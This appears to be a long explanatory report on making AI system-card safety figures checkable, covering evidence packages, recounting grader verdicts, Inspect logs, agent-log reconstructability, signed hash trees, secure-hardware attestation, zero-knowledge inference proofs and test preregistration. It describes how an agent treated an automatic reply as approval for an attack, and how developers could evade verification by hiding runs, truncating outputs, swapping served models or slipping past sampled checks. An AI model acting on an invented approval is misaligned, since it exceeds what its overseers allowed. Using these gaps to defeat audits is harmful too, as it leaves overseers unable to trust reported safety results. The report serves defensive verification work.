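To recompute a system card's claim that a model was "safe on 98.8% of 1,000 harmful requests", a checker needs to know which verdicts and which counting rule produced that figure. An evidence package provides this link for one figure. It contains the logs, the grader's verdicts, the scoring code and a list of the files. The developer probably has most of these on its servers after a test run, so the extra work is mainly choosing the right files, freezing their versions and linking them to the published figure.

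### A package for the invented figure

A package for the invented 98.8% might contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim identifier | HR-1, for the sentence "safe on 98.8% of 1,000 harmful requests" in version 1.0 of the card |
| Metric definition | Outputs marked "safe", divided by all requests not excluded, to one decimal place. Exclude and list crashed runs; count timeouts as unsafe |
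| Model and settings | Exact model version, system prompt, temperature, token limit and harness version; filters off; one attempt per request |
| Test set | Version 3, with an identifier for each of the 1,000 requests |
| Outputs | The model's full response to each request |
| Verdicts | One row per request, with the grader's version |
| Exclusions | None |
| Scoring code | The script that turned the verdicts into the figure |
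| Expected result | 988 safe, 12 unsafe, 0 excluded; 98.8% |
| Access | Anyone may download the verdicts and code; approved checkers may read the requests and outputs |
| File hashes | One for each file |

The claim identifier includes the card's version because cards change. For example, a link from Astra's original HealthBench scores to "the Astra card" would now lead to the corrected scores. The expected result gives counts as well as a percentage because several counts can round to the same percentage. In a test with 10,000 requests, ten counts would round to 98.8%.

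Each row of the verdict file is short. The row for one of the 12 unsafe outputs might look like this:

```
item:         HR-0417
category:     weapons
run status:   completed
output hash:  5be1...c09a
grader:       safety-grader 2.1
verdict:      unsafe
```

The hash, shortened here, ties the verdict to one output. If someone later replaced that output with a milder one, the new output's hash would not match the one in the row.

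The rows contain no dangerous text, so the developer could publish all thousand even if it restricted access to the requests and outputs. Anyone could then recompute the 98.8%, but only approved checkers could rescore the outputs.

### Running the check

A checker with the package would work through four steps:

1. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with the list.
2. Compare the identifiers in the verdict file with those in the test set. Each of the 1,000 should appear exactly once, either with a verdict or in the list of exclusions.
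3. Count the verdicts according to the metric definition.
4. Compare the answer with the expected result in the package and with the sentence in the card.

In the third step, none of the 1,000 requests is excluded, so the denominator is 1,000 and the result is 988 / 1,000 = 0.988, or 98.8%.

The checker should write this count from scratch before running the developer's script, because the script may contain the mistake. Suppose the script subtracts the unsafe verdicts from the total. In the earlier example where 200 requests crashed, the crashed rows have no verdict, so the script counts them as safe. It calculates 1,000 − 12 = 988 and produces 98.8% every time anyone runs it. A checker who counts the rows marked "safe" and leaves out the crashed runs, as the definition requires, gets the correct 98.5%.

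### Mistakes that a recount finds

A wrong denominator is easy to spot if the verdict file includes each request's category. Suppose again that all 12 unsafe outputs came from the 100 requests about weapons. If the card gave the safe rate for weapons requests as 98.8% instead of 88%, someone must have divided by all 1,000 requests instead of those 100.

Undisclosed exclusions are harder to find because the verdict file may look complete. Suppose the test set has 1,020 requests and the developer left 20 of them out of the file. The remaining 1,000 rows still give 98.8%, and a checker can find the omission only by comparing the file with the test set. Even without seeing the missing outputs, the checker can calculate the range of possible safe rates, from 96.9% if all 20 were unsafe to 98.8% if all 20 were safe.

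Recounting can also catch copying mistakes, which can occur even in prominent figures. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of "coding deception", where lower is better. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI's GPT-5 launch hit by chart controversy* reports that the labels gave 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older model o3, although o3's bar was much taller. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* notes that the new number fits the original bar heights, which suggests that someone had mislabeled the bar. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "people were working late and were very tired."

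The wrong label, 50%, made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as the corrected label, 16.5%, so OpenAI probably didn't choose it to flatter the model. Viewers could spot the problem because the chart showed the same result as both a number and a bar. If OpenAI had put the 50% in a table, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt it. If a package included an expected result, the company's own software could compare it with the published figure before publication. The corrected label matches the bar, but someone would have to count the individual results to confirm that 16.5% is right.

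To avoid copying mistakes, a script can insert every reported number into the text, as in the workflow that *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) describes. This reduces the risk of mistakes but doesn't remove it. Zhou and Yu's own software kept printing a note that someone had written when a register was empty, even after the register had filled up.

### Mistakes that it misses

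A recount can't show that the test took place. Someone could make up a thousand rows of outputs, compute the hashes and produce a package that passes every step. Signatures and secure hardware can make this fraud harder.

A recount also doesn't reveal tests that the developer left out. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1.5%, so that a run of 1,000 requests produces 15 unsafe outputs on average. If the developer runs the test five times, the best run will typically have only 10 or 11. The developer could publish that run's safe rate, 98.9% or 99.0%, with an accurate package for the run. A checker would need a list of all five runs, and preferably a plan written beforehand for which ones count.

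The run itself may also be misconfigured, as it was for Astra's first HealthBench scores. Someone with an evidence package might have noticed the problem by comparing its settings with the intended configuration, but not by counting verdicts alone.

A recount also doesn't check the design of the developer's test. The requests may be too easy, or the grader may miss unsafe answers. Approved checkers could look for both problems in the restricted files, but this requires judgement and takes far longer than redoing the arithmetic.

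### A paper that comes with its records

Gautam and colleagues provide something close to an evidence package for a whole research paper. Their testing tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. One plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third grades the conversation. For each run, SimpleAudit stores:

- the identity of all three models, with their provider and sampling settings
- the version of the test scenarios, the limit on the conversation's length and the grading instructions
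- the full conversation, the verdict, the score and the number of tokens used

According to the paper, a public repository holds all the raw records and the scripts that generate every table, figure and statistical interval. The records are ordinary JSON files, so a checker can also count the results without those scripts.

The paper's comparison of the Borealis and Gemma 3 model families shows why the records are useful even when the tables are detailed. On a 100-point scale where higher is safer, the largest Borealis model scored 6.0 points more than the largest Gemma model across 36 Norwegian scenarios. The differences by category were 8.2 points for healthcare, 1.6 for language, 8.2 for public services and 5.0 for safety. The paper describes the overall number as an average across the four categories, but a plain average of those differences is 5.75, not 6.0.

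This is probably because the categories have different numbers of scenarios. With 10, 8, 10 and 8 scenarios, the weighted average is 6.0. The same weights reproduce the overall difference at the three smaller model sizes, so the published arithmetic appears to be correct. Readers without the records have to infer these weights from the tables instead of counting the scenarios.

Reviewers can also rescore the stored conversations. Gautam and colleagues had graders of several sizes mark the same conversations, and so found that the smallest one missed many serious failures. Because most of the models can run on an outside reviewer's own computers, the reviewer could also repeat the tests with a more persistent simulated user.

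The paper also includes a "claim contract", which lists the claims a score can and can't support. For instance, a user may claim that one model scored higher than another if the scenarios, grading instructions, other two models, settings and number of runs were the same. The score doesn't support a claim that the model is legally compliant or safe in general. A similar entry in an evidence package would take a sentence or two and make it harder to turn "safe on 98.8% of 1,000 harmful requests" into "98.8% safe".

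### What an Inspect log contains

Testers who use AISI's Inspect software get much of an evidence package automatically. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. The main parts are:

- the run's status, which is "started", "success" or "error"
- the task, model, creation time and generation settings
- each test item, with its input, output, target answer and score
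- the overall results, plus the combined score for each item if the model attempted it several times
- token use, errors and later edits to the log's labels and descriptions

For the invented figure, the items would contain the outputs and verdicts, and the overall results would contain the 98.8%. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes a function that turns the log into a table with one row per item, so a checker can count the rows directly. A checker who doesn't use Python can print the log's contents as JSON with a command documented in UK AISI's *inspect log*.

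A log can be several gigabytes, so Inspect lets users read the header alone, which contains the settings and total scores but not the items. A developer that released only the header would disclose a lot of useful information, but nobody could recompute the figure from it.

By default, Inspect keeps the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. This is enough to show that the software was sending requests in the right form, but a checker can see the raw exchange for all 1,000 requests only if the tester turned on full logging. The tester should also give every item its own fixed identifier. Inspect can number the items automatically, but if someone shuffles the test set and then resumes an interrupted run, Inspect may not be able to match the old results to the right items.

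Inspect also records changes. If a tester resumes an interrupted run, Inspect writes a new log and keeps the old one. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes functions for correcting a score, marking an item as invalid and recalculating the totals. The log can store who invalidated an item, when and why, and it keeps a history of edited scores. It can also record settings, such as a time limit, that someone changed partway through a run.

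This history is useful for honest corrections but doesn't prevent tampering, because it depends on people using the editing functions. Ordinary code can also open a log, change it and save it.

If the developer wrote its own scoring rule, Inspect needs the developer's task file to recalculate the totals, and loading that file runs the developer's code on the checker's computer. AISI advises users to allow this only for logs they trust. A checker who doesn't trust the developer could use an isolated computer or count the item scores independently.

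The package should also name the version of Inspect. UK AISI's release notes list a fix for damaged logs that earlier versions read as empty, and another for a conversion that dropped the combined scores from some files. Two checkers could therefore open the same file with different versions and see different contents.

To connect an Inspect log to the system card, the developer still has to add which published sentence relies on the log, why they chose this run over another, and who may read the outputs. Exports from commercial software need the same additions, even when they are thorough. LatticeFlow's *Download and Upload Evidence* describes exporting a run's outputs and scores, with snapshots of everything the evaluation used, so that someone else can reproduce the results without calling the model again.

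### Tests of agents need more records

A refusal test is unusually easy to document because each request has one output and one verdict. Agents take many steps and use tools, and tests of them often support claims about why something happened. For example, AISI found that Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval for an attack. A checker could verify the attack rate from a list of successful and unsuccessful attacks, but would need the reply, the commands that followed and the rules in force to assess the claim about approval.

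*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a "reconstructability" metric to measure whether the records are good enough for such a claim. The metric covers eight properties of a decision.

| Property | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The tools the agent used, its instructions to them, the results and the effects |
| Permission recoverability | The action requested, the answer, and the rule and authority behind it |
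| Monitor visibility | The material a monitoring system received, and its score |
| Policy-state visibility | The version of the rules in force at the time |
| Responsibility attribution | The agent, step or person that made the decision |
| Counterfactual replayability | Enough detail to repeat the decision with one condition changed |
| Claim sufficiency | Enough evidence to decide the particular claim |
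| Evaluation-awareness confounding | Any signs that the agent knew it was in a test |

Each property has a fixed list of required evidence, and its score is the share of that list present in the records. Suppose the log of an attack contains all four required pieces of evidence about the action but only two of the four about permission, so the scores are 1.0 and 0.5. If the claim depends on both properties, its score is 0.5, the lower of the two. Solozobov uses the minimum because a detailed record of the agent's actions can't make up for a missing record of what it was permitted to do.

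The scores go on an Evidence Sufficiency Card, which also lists the missing evidence. A card can show that the evidence is insufficient, which does not mean the claim is false.

Solozobov's released software is simpler than this design. It checks 12 fields, including the model version, the grader's identity, errors and tool calls. A field scores 1 if it is present, 0.5 if it is partly present and 0 if it is missing, and the final score is the average. Solozobov tried it on four inputs.

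| Input | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log from a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Invented log in Inspect's style | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The highest score went to a log that Solozobov made up to test the software. It scored well because it had an entry for nearly every field, and a dishonest developer could make up a log like that too. Solozobov says the metric measures whether the evidence is there, not whether it is correct.

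Both public logs score 0.458, but they have different gaps. The coding log doesn't identify any grader, while the web-research log includes a grader's verdict but has an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. A checker would learn more from the list of gaps than from the score. The score is also somewhat too high for the coding log, because two of its three "present" fields didn't come from the log. The person running the software supplied one, and the software wrote the other. Without those two fields, the coding log would score 0.35.

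The range from 0.458 to 0.833 is weak evidence about AI safety tests in general, because four inputs are too few and the people who shared the two public logs never intended them to support a decision to release a model. The full eight-property metric has no measured results yet. Solozobov, the sole author, decided what evidence each property requires, and nobody has tested whether other experts would require the same evidence.

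The study didn't replay any decisions either. Solozobov argues that a replay would have been impossible because the records lacked necessary details. For example, none of the three logs from actual runs identified the exact model version. That is a good reason not to attempt a replay with these logs, but we still don't know whether replaying decisions would change anyone's view of a claim. The list of properties is a useful guide to what an agent's log should contain, even if the scores aren't ready for use.

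### Linked evidence can be inadequate

A developer could link every figure in a system card to a file and still leave many claims poorly supported. Zhou and Yu measured this problem outside AI safety, in their own research writing. Their main case was a project on Chinese provincial research funding, done with help from language models. They kept a register of the claims in their text and linked each claim to evidence.

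All 167 registered claims had at least one piece of linked evidence. An audit examined 30 of them, chosen by a formula the team had fixed beforehand, and judged that only 10 had sufficient evidence. Because the sample was small, the share of all 167 claims with sufficient evidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, still far below the 100% that had links.

The register was also incomplete. Software identified 398 sentences in the text that appeared to make a claim, and 247 of them (62%) had no entry. The statement that "100% of registered claims have linked evidence" was still true because it covered only claims in the register. A system card could have the same problem if the developer created evidence packages only for its tidiest figures. To prevent this, someone other than the developer could list the figures in the card and count how many have packages.

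These results are provisional, and the team was observing itself. The 10 out of 30 may make the evidence look worse than it was. The auditors found some faulty links to evidence, but under the rules they couldn't change their verdicts after the team had noted the faults for correction. Some claims may therefore have failed because a link led to the wrong place, even though good evidence existed. But a bad link is almost as unhelpful as no evidence to a reader trying to check a figure.

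The team also had to withdraw a set of files it had built for a second review. The files passed every automatic comparison with their source, but they contained unfilled placeholders and file locations where the reviewers needed values and quotations, so nobody could reach a decision from them. The team then added a rule that before any future review, someone unfamiliar with the project must complete one judgement using only the material provided. A developer could test an evidence package in the same way, by asking a colleague from another team to reproduce the 98.8% figure using only that package.

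Zhou and Yu's counts don't show how many of the other 20 claims conflicted with their evidence and how many had too little evidence to judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate these outcomes in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They audited claims by automated research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, and classified each claim as supported, mismatched or unverifiable. A claim is mismatched if, for example, the system tested a replacement for a model but attributed the result to an addition to it.

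The paper combines mismatched and unverifiable claims into a single "claim drift rate", which can mislead readers who don't look at the counts. On one task, a rival system had a drift rate of 100% for claims about whether its code matched the method it described. None of the 16 claims was a confirmed mismatch, because the records were too incomplete to check them. XCIENTIST's own rates were between 3.6% and 16.7%, based on 26 unverifiable claims and 3 confirmed mismatches.

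Someone checking a system card should report a figure that doesn't match its records separately from one whose records are missing. If the verdicts give 98.5% and the card gives 98.8%, the developer needs to correct the figure. If the verdict file is missing, the figure may still be right, and the developer needs to provide the file.

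## Proving that the records are genuine and complete

Recounting the records in an evidence package can't show whether they are genuine and complete. To find out, a checker has to answer four separate questions, which takes more than one technique.

| Question | What helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the records after the run? | Signed logs and hash trees | Whether the records were true to begin with |
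| Did the named model produce them? | Attestation from secure hardware, or a cryptographic proof | Whether customers get the same model |
| Is it the deployed model? | A published hash of the model, checked again while it serves customers | Changes to anything the hash doesn't cover, such as filters |
| Are any runs missing? | Registration before the test, and independent counts of model calls | Runs on a copy of the model that nobody counts |

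A developer can already show whether records have been altered, with almost no effort or expense. Missing runs are the hardest problem, and the available remedies only partly solve it.

### Signed logs and hash trees

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the verdict for request 417, the hash of that entry changes and entry 418 no longer matches it. Repairing entry 418 breaks entry 419, and so on to the end of the log. The developer signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

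The developer still holds the private key, so it could rebuild the whole chain with better verdicts and sign it again. To rule this out, it has to give the last hash to someone else as soon as the run ends. It could post the hash to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has an architecture for such logs. The working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows the architecture as a proposed standard from June 2026. The architecture covers digital supply chains in general, but a developer could use the same kind of log for test records.

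A checker who may see only one record can verify it more easily with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, than with a chain. For 1,000 records, the developer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, which leaves 500. Repeating this gives 250, 125, 63 and so on, until a single hash, the root, remains after ten rounds. The developer publishes the root. A checker who receives the record for request 417 also needs the neighbouring hash from each round, about 10 hashes, to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For a million records, the checker would need about 20.

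This suits dangerous material because the developer could show an approved checker one of the 12 unsafe outputs in the invented example and prove that it belongs to the published set, without showing the other 999 records. The developer should add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short record, such as a request number with the verdict "unsafe", and confirm the guess by hashing it.

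*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign claims about a model and tie them to the hash of the model file. The claims would include hashes of evaluation checks, so nobody could attach one version's results to another. A company could then refuse to load a model whose claims don't match its file. The paper has no measurements yet, and it warns that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Similarly, a signature on test records can show that nobody has changed the outputs since the developer signed them, but not that the outputs are real.

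### Running the test inside secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement that particular code ran on particular inputs. The most practical way to produce one is with a processor that has a secure mode, which encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. A remote checker compares this hash with the hash of the published software, then verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

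Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this to safety tests in which neither side trusts the other. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the developer could prepare for them. The design has three steps:

1. If the full model is too large for the secure hardware, the developer makes a compressed version there. The hardware attests that the compressed version came from the full one.
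2. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test, each after checking an attestation. The hardware runs the test and publishes the result in a transparency log, with hashes of the model, test code and test data.
3. When a user later wants an answer, the secure hardware loads the model only if its hash matches the tested one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer.

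The attestation in step 2 shows which model produced the result, and the one in step 3 shows whether users are getting that model.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors and no GPU. Because memory was limited, the team used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in the enclave and in three ordinary set-ups. The table leaves out the set-up with twice as many processor cores as the enclave.

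| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost of running in the enclave as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure matches the prices, but 21.7 is the ratio between the processor without an enclave and the GPU. The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

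A short test in the enclave would still be affordable. If the responses in the invented example averaged 300 tokens, the enclave would take about 45 hours and cost about $17, while the GPU would take 25 minutes and cost 36 cents. Tests of agents can take much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network used 73.1 million tokens. At the enclave's speed, that many tokens would take more than a year, even with this small model.

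Nearly all of the slowdown comes from the missing GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores outside an enclave. Newer GPUs have their own secure mode. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 in which this mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one. Schnabl and colleagues saw the lack of support for several linked GPUs as a limit on model size. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a later generation of chips that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a protected model can run across several. If the H100 measurements are representative, speed is no longer a good reason to avoid attestation.

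Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could test the compressed version of a model, deploy the full one, and convince others that the test is a valid approximation. But the compressed version scored 7.5 points lower on the knowledge test, partly because of its lower precision and partly because of a different context size. An attestation that one model came from another doesn't make their scores interchangeable, and their refusal rates could differ too.

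Anyone who relies on an attestation also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, including its signing keys and firmware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure processors, and some of these flaws exposed protected data or let an attacker interfere with the program. Manufacturers can fix a flaw and stop accepting attestations from vulnerable versions, but a system card may rely on an attestation from before the fix.

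Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. A checker could then rely on whichever attestation they trusted. But the weights and test questions would be on every machine, so a single compromised machine could leak them.

### Proving the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, such as their hash, which fixes them without revealing them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment turn a given input into a given output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker can confirm that the equations hold without learning the weights.

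*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system for proving whole evaluations this way. The developer runs the test normally, proves each output separately, and publishes the proofs with the hash of the weights. If the outputs are sensitive, a further proof can cover the counting step and reveal only the total. For a refusal test, that proof would presumably also have to cover the grader, which may itself be a large model.

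The language model South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, which was very small even in 2024, yet one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219 GB file. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates, so at that speed 1,000 responses of 300 tokens would take about 26 years on one machine. South and colleagues noted that the proofs can run in parallel and that a developer can "predict, then prove", giving the answer immediately and the proof later.

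By late 2026 researchers had proved calculations by models more than a million times larger.

| Work | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | Not comparable with the GPUs below |
| Solberg, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One GPU |
| FlashProve, 2026, as Solberg describes it | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch of 24 | One GPU |

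Much of the improvement comes from new methods designed for GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, still took about 526 seconds on 32 processor threads with only 16 tokens of context.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If each request and response together filled 4,096 tokens, a developer could prove all 1,000 responses in the invented test for about $64, in about 26 hours on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens, but it would cost little compared with preparing a system card.

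Sable's proofs don't hide the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, its proofs are about 18.8 MB per request, but by default each covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a complete one. In a safety test, a response that starts with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions anyway would look safe if someone removed the second half. Sable proves every token and the rule for stopping.

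### The proved model may differ from the served one

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs need exact arithmetic. Developers normally serve models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the server's workload. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number and floating-point versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The two versions can therefore produce quite different responses to the same request. Their refusal rates may still be close, but the proof can't show that.

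A developer could avoid the mismatch and get exact proofs by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg built software for this, and with one request at a time it was slightly faster than a common compressed version of the model. But with 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the compressed version's speed. The whole-number model also scored slightly lower than the usual version on standard tests.

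Song instead proposes to prove the floating-point calculation as it actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. The system checks only a random sample of the calculation to reduce the computation needed. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work in a category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching the whole response to a cheaper model, would affect more than half. But a developer that wants a better safety score may need to change only a few words, and Song explicitly excludes that kind of tampering from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires more samples, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

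Even with the 50% threshold, Song's fullest tests with hidden weights used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of responses. Parts of the system's security proof are also unfinished.

Spot checks take less computation than full proofs but reveal more about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer builds a hash tree over the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals the few values that a checker asks for. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof of Llama 2 7B by zkLLM, an older system. The developer has to reveal some weights along with the values, so repeated checks could expose a closed model.

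*VeriLLM* (2025) also commits to intermediate values in hash trees, then picks unpredictable positions for checkers to rerun. The order matters because a developer that knew the positions in advance could do the work correctly at those positions and skip it elsewhere. Thirty random checks would find at least one error about 96% of the time if 10% of the positions were wrong, but only about 26% of the time if 1% were wrong.

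*IMMACULATE* (2026) rates secure hardware as robust and efficient but dependent on special equipment, and cryptographic proofs as robust but inefficient. Statistical tests of a model's outputs are efficient and need no special equipment, but a provider that adapts to them can often escape detection. For the records behind a system card, secure hardware looks like the best choice for now because it can run the developer's normal model at close to normal speed. The main remaining concern is whether the hardware's manufacturer can be trusted.

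### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A proof about a test run doesn't show that customers will get the same system a month later. Song lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers, such as using a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely or reducing the reasoning effort. A provider might also strengthen its filters after a test, in which case the published figure would understate the system's safety.

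*Attestable Audit* (2026), a different design from Schnabl and colleagues' despite its name, uses a hash of the model's weights to show that customers are getting the model that was tested. A program in secure hardware tests the model and certifies its score, for example on resistance to prompt injection, along with the hash. Later, the server that answers customers runs open-source software in secure hardware. This software hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in its attestation. Customers can check that the two hashes match without seeing the weights.

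An identity for the deployed system should cover the system prompt, filters and other settings as well as the weights, because a change to the system prompt alone can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that comes close to this. It runs a language model in secure hardware and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A product like GPT-5, which routes requests among several models, would need an entry for each model and for the router.

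South and colleagues propose that a user who doubts an answer could also challenge the provider to prove that the tested model produced it. The user or the provider would have to pay for the proof, so challenges would be occasional. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 100 random challenges would catch at least one case about 63% of the time. The provider would need to keep enough information about each request to prove later which model answered it, including any random choices the model made.

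### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way to combine several of these techniques for system cards. Tang objected that outsiders can't confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that its transcript is complete. Tang thinks operating systems set a better example, because their makers list a hash for each component so that people can confirm that two copies contain the same software. Two models sold under the same version number on different days might be different.

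In Tang's first step, the developer would publish an identity hash in the name of every model version it deploys. The developer would also make the model's calculations deterministic, so that the same request and settings always give the same output. Ordinary customers can't hash files on the developer's servers, so they can't check the published hash at first. But someone who later obtains the files can hash them, replay an old request and compare the answer with the original. For the replay to work, the developer must control the rounding and sampling that normally make answers vary, and save the settings for each request.

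The second step is to run the system card's tests inside secure hardware, which would record and attest to complete transcripts and input hashes. Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes only a total score, which keeps the test secret but prevents checkers from recomputing the score. With full transcripts, a permitted checker could recompute the total, rescore the outputs and confirm that the total and the outputs came from the attested run.

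In the third step, the developer puts an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow and commits to a schedule for releasing it. Tang suggests, for example, releasing the model once public models surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks. After the release, people could hash the model, compare the hash with the published identity and replay the transcripts. Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

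Escrow would give the developer a reason to be honest now, because a false record might be discovered later. But the check could come years after customers have moved on to newer models, or never. If a model remained better than public ones at a single dangerous task, Tang's example condition would keep it in escrow indefinitely. Someone also has to decide when the condition is met, and the developer has an interest in that decision.

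To make a replay possible, the escrow copy would need to include the system prompt, filters, harness and serving software as well as the weights. The replay might also need the same type of chip. The escrow holder would have to protect all the files from theft, and a developer might reasonably worry about placing its most valuable files with another organisation. Splitting the decryption key among several organisations would reduce the risk of theft by any one of them but make the release harder to arrange.

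The identity hash is the easiest step to adopt, and publishing one would stop a developer from quietly attaching old test results to a new file. The recorded run would add more for someone checking a system card soon after release. But neither step reveals whether the developer also ran the test at other times and withheld the results.

### Why an intact record can still be incomplete

A hash chain can show that someone deleted an entry from a log, but not that the developer left out a whole run. If someone deletes entry 417, a checker will notice because entry 418 still contains the missing entry's hash. But if the developer runs the whole test five times, keeps a separate log for each run and deletes four of the logs, the remaining chain will still pass the check.

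*Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an IETF internet draft, deals with the same problem in automated access to databases. A program called a gateway issues a signed receipt each time it retrieves data, but a user who bypasses the gateway leaves no receipt. Doğru therefore proposes comparing the receipts with the database's own activity count. The draft is one person's work in progress, not a standard, and had reached version 08 by 19 November 2026.

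Secure hardware has the same weakness. The developer could practise on an ordinary machine, adjust the system prompt until the score improved, and then produce a flawless attested record in the official run. Keeping the questions secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, makes practice harder but doesn't solve the problem, because their threat model excludes attacks that block communication. A developer that controlled the network could presumably see an unwelcome result, keep it out of the public log and run the test again.

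### Registering a test before running it

The developer can partly remedy this by registering each test in a transparency log before running it. The entry for the invented figure might contain hashes of the model and the test set, the grader's version, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. The log adds a date that the developer can't change. When the system card comes out, a reader can check whether it reports a result for every registered run.

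Registration would expose the selective reporting described in the previous section, in which a developer runs a test five times and publishes only the best run. If the developer had registered all five runs and promised to report their average, it would have to publish that average or explain the missing runs.

The test questions can stay secret, because the entry needs only their hash. South and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could publish the hash of a private benchmark and then show how successive models score on it without releasing the questions. If the developer commits to the model before an outside tester chooses the questions, it can't have trained the model on that particular selection.

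A developer could still run the test privately and register it only after getting a good result. Doğru writes of records in general that if someone chooses which cases to examine after learning the results, a complete record of those cases is "an exact record of a decided question." Using test questions the developer has never seen reduces this risk, as does having an outside tester control when the test starts.

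Testers also need trial runs to find faults in their software. OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench evaluations show why the first run should not always count. A register could label trial runs as trials and keep dated corrections, so readers could see each change and decide whether the reason for it was convincing. Registration of AI tests still seems rare, judging by the empty preregistration field in Evaluation Cards.

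### Counting the model's calls independently

The other partial remedy is to compare the test logs with a count kept by someone else. Suppose the test logs contain 1,000 requests, but the model's servers received 5,000 from the evaluation team that week. The extra 4,000 could be four unreported runs of the test.

They could also have an innocent explanation. The harness may have retried failed requests, or the team may have been working on a different test. Doğru warns against comparing counts one to one, because a single request from a user can cause several operations in a database. The draft instead sorts each item into one of five groups:

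- **Matched:** the item appears in both sets of records.
- **Observed without a receipt:** the database recorded activity that no receipt covers.
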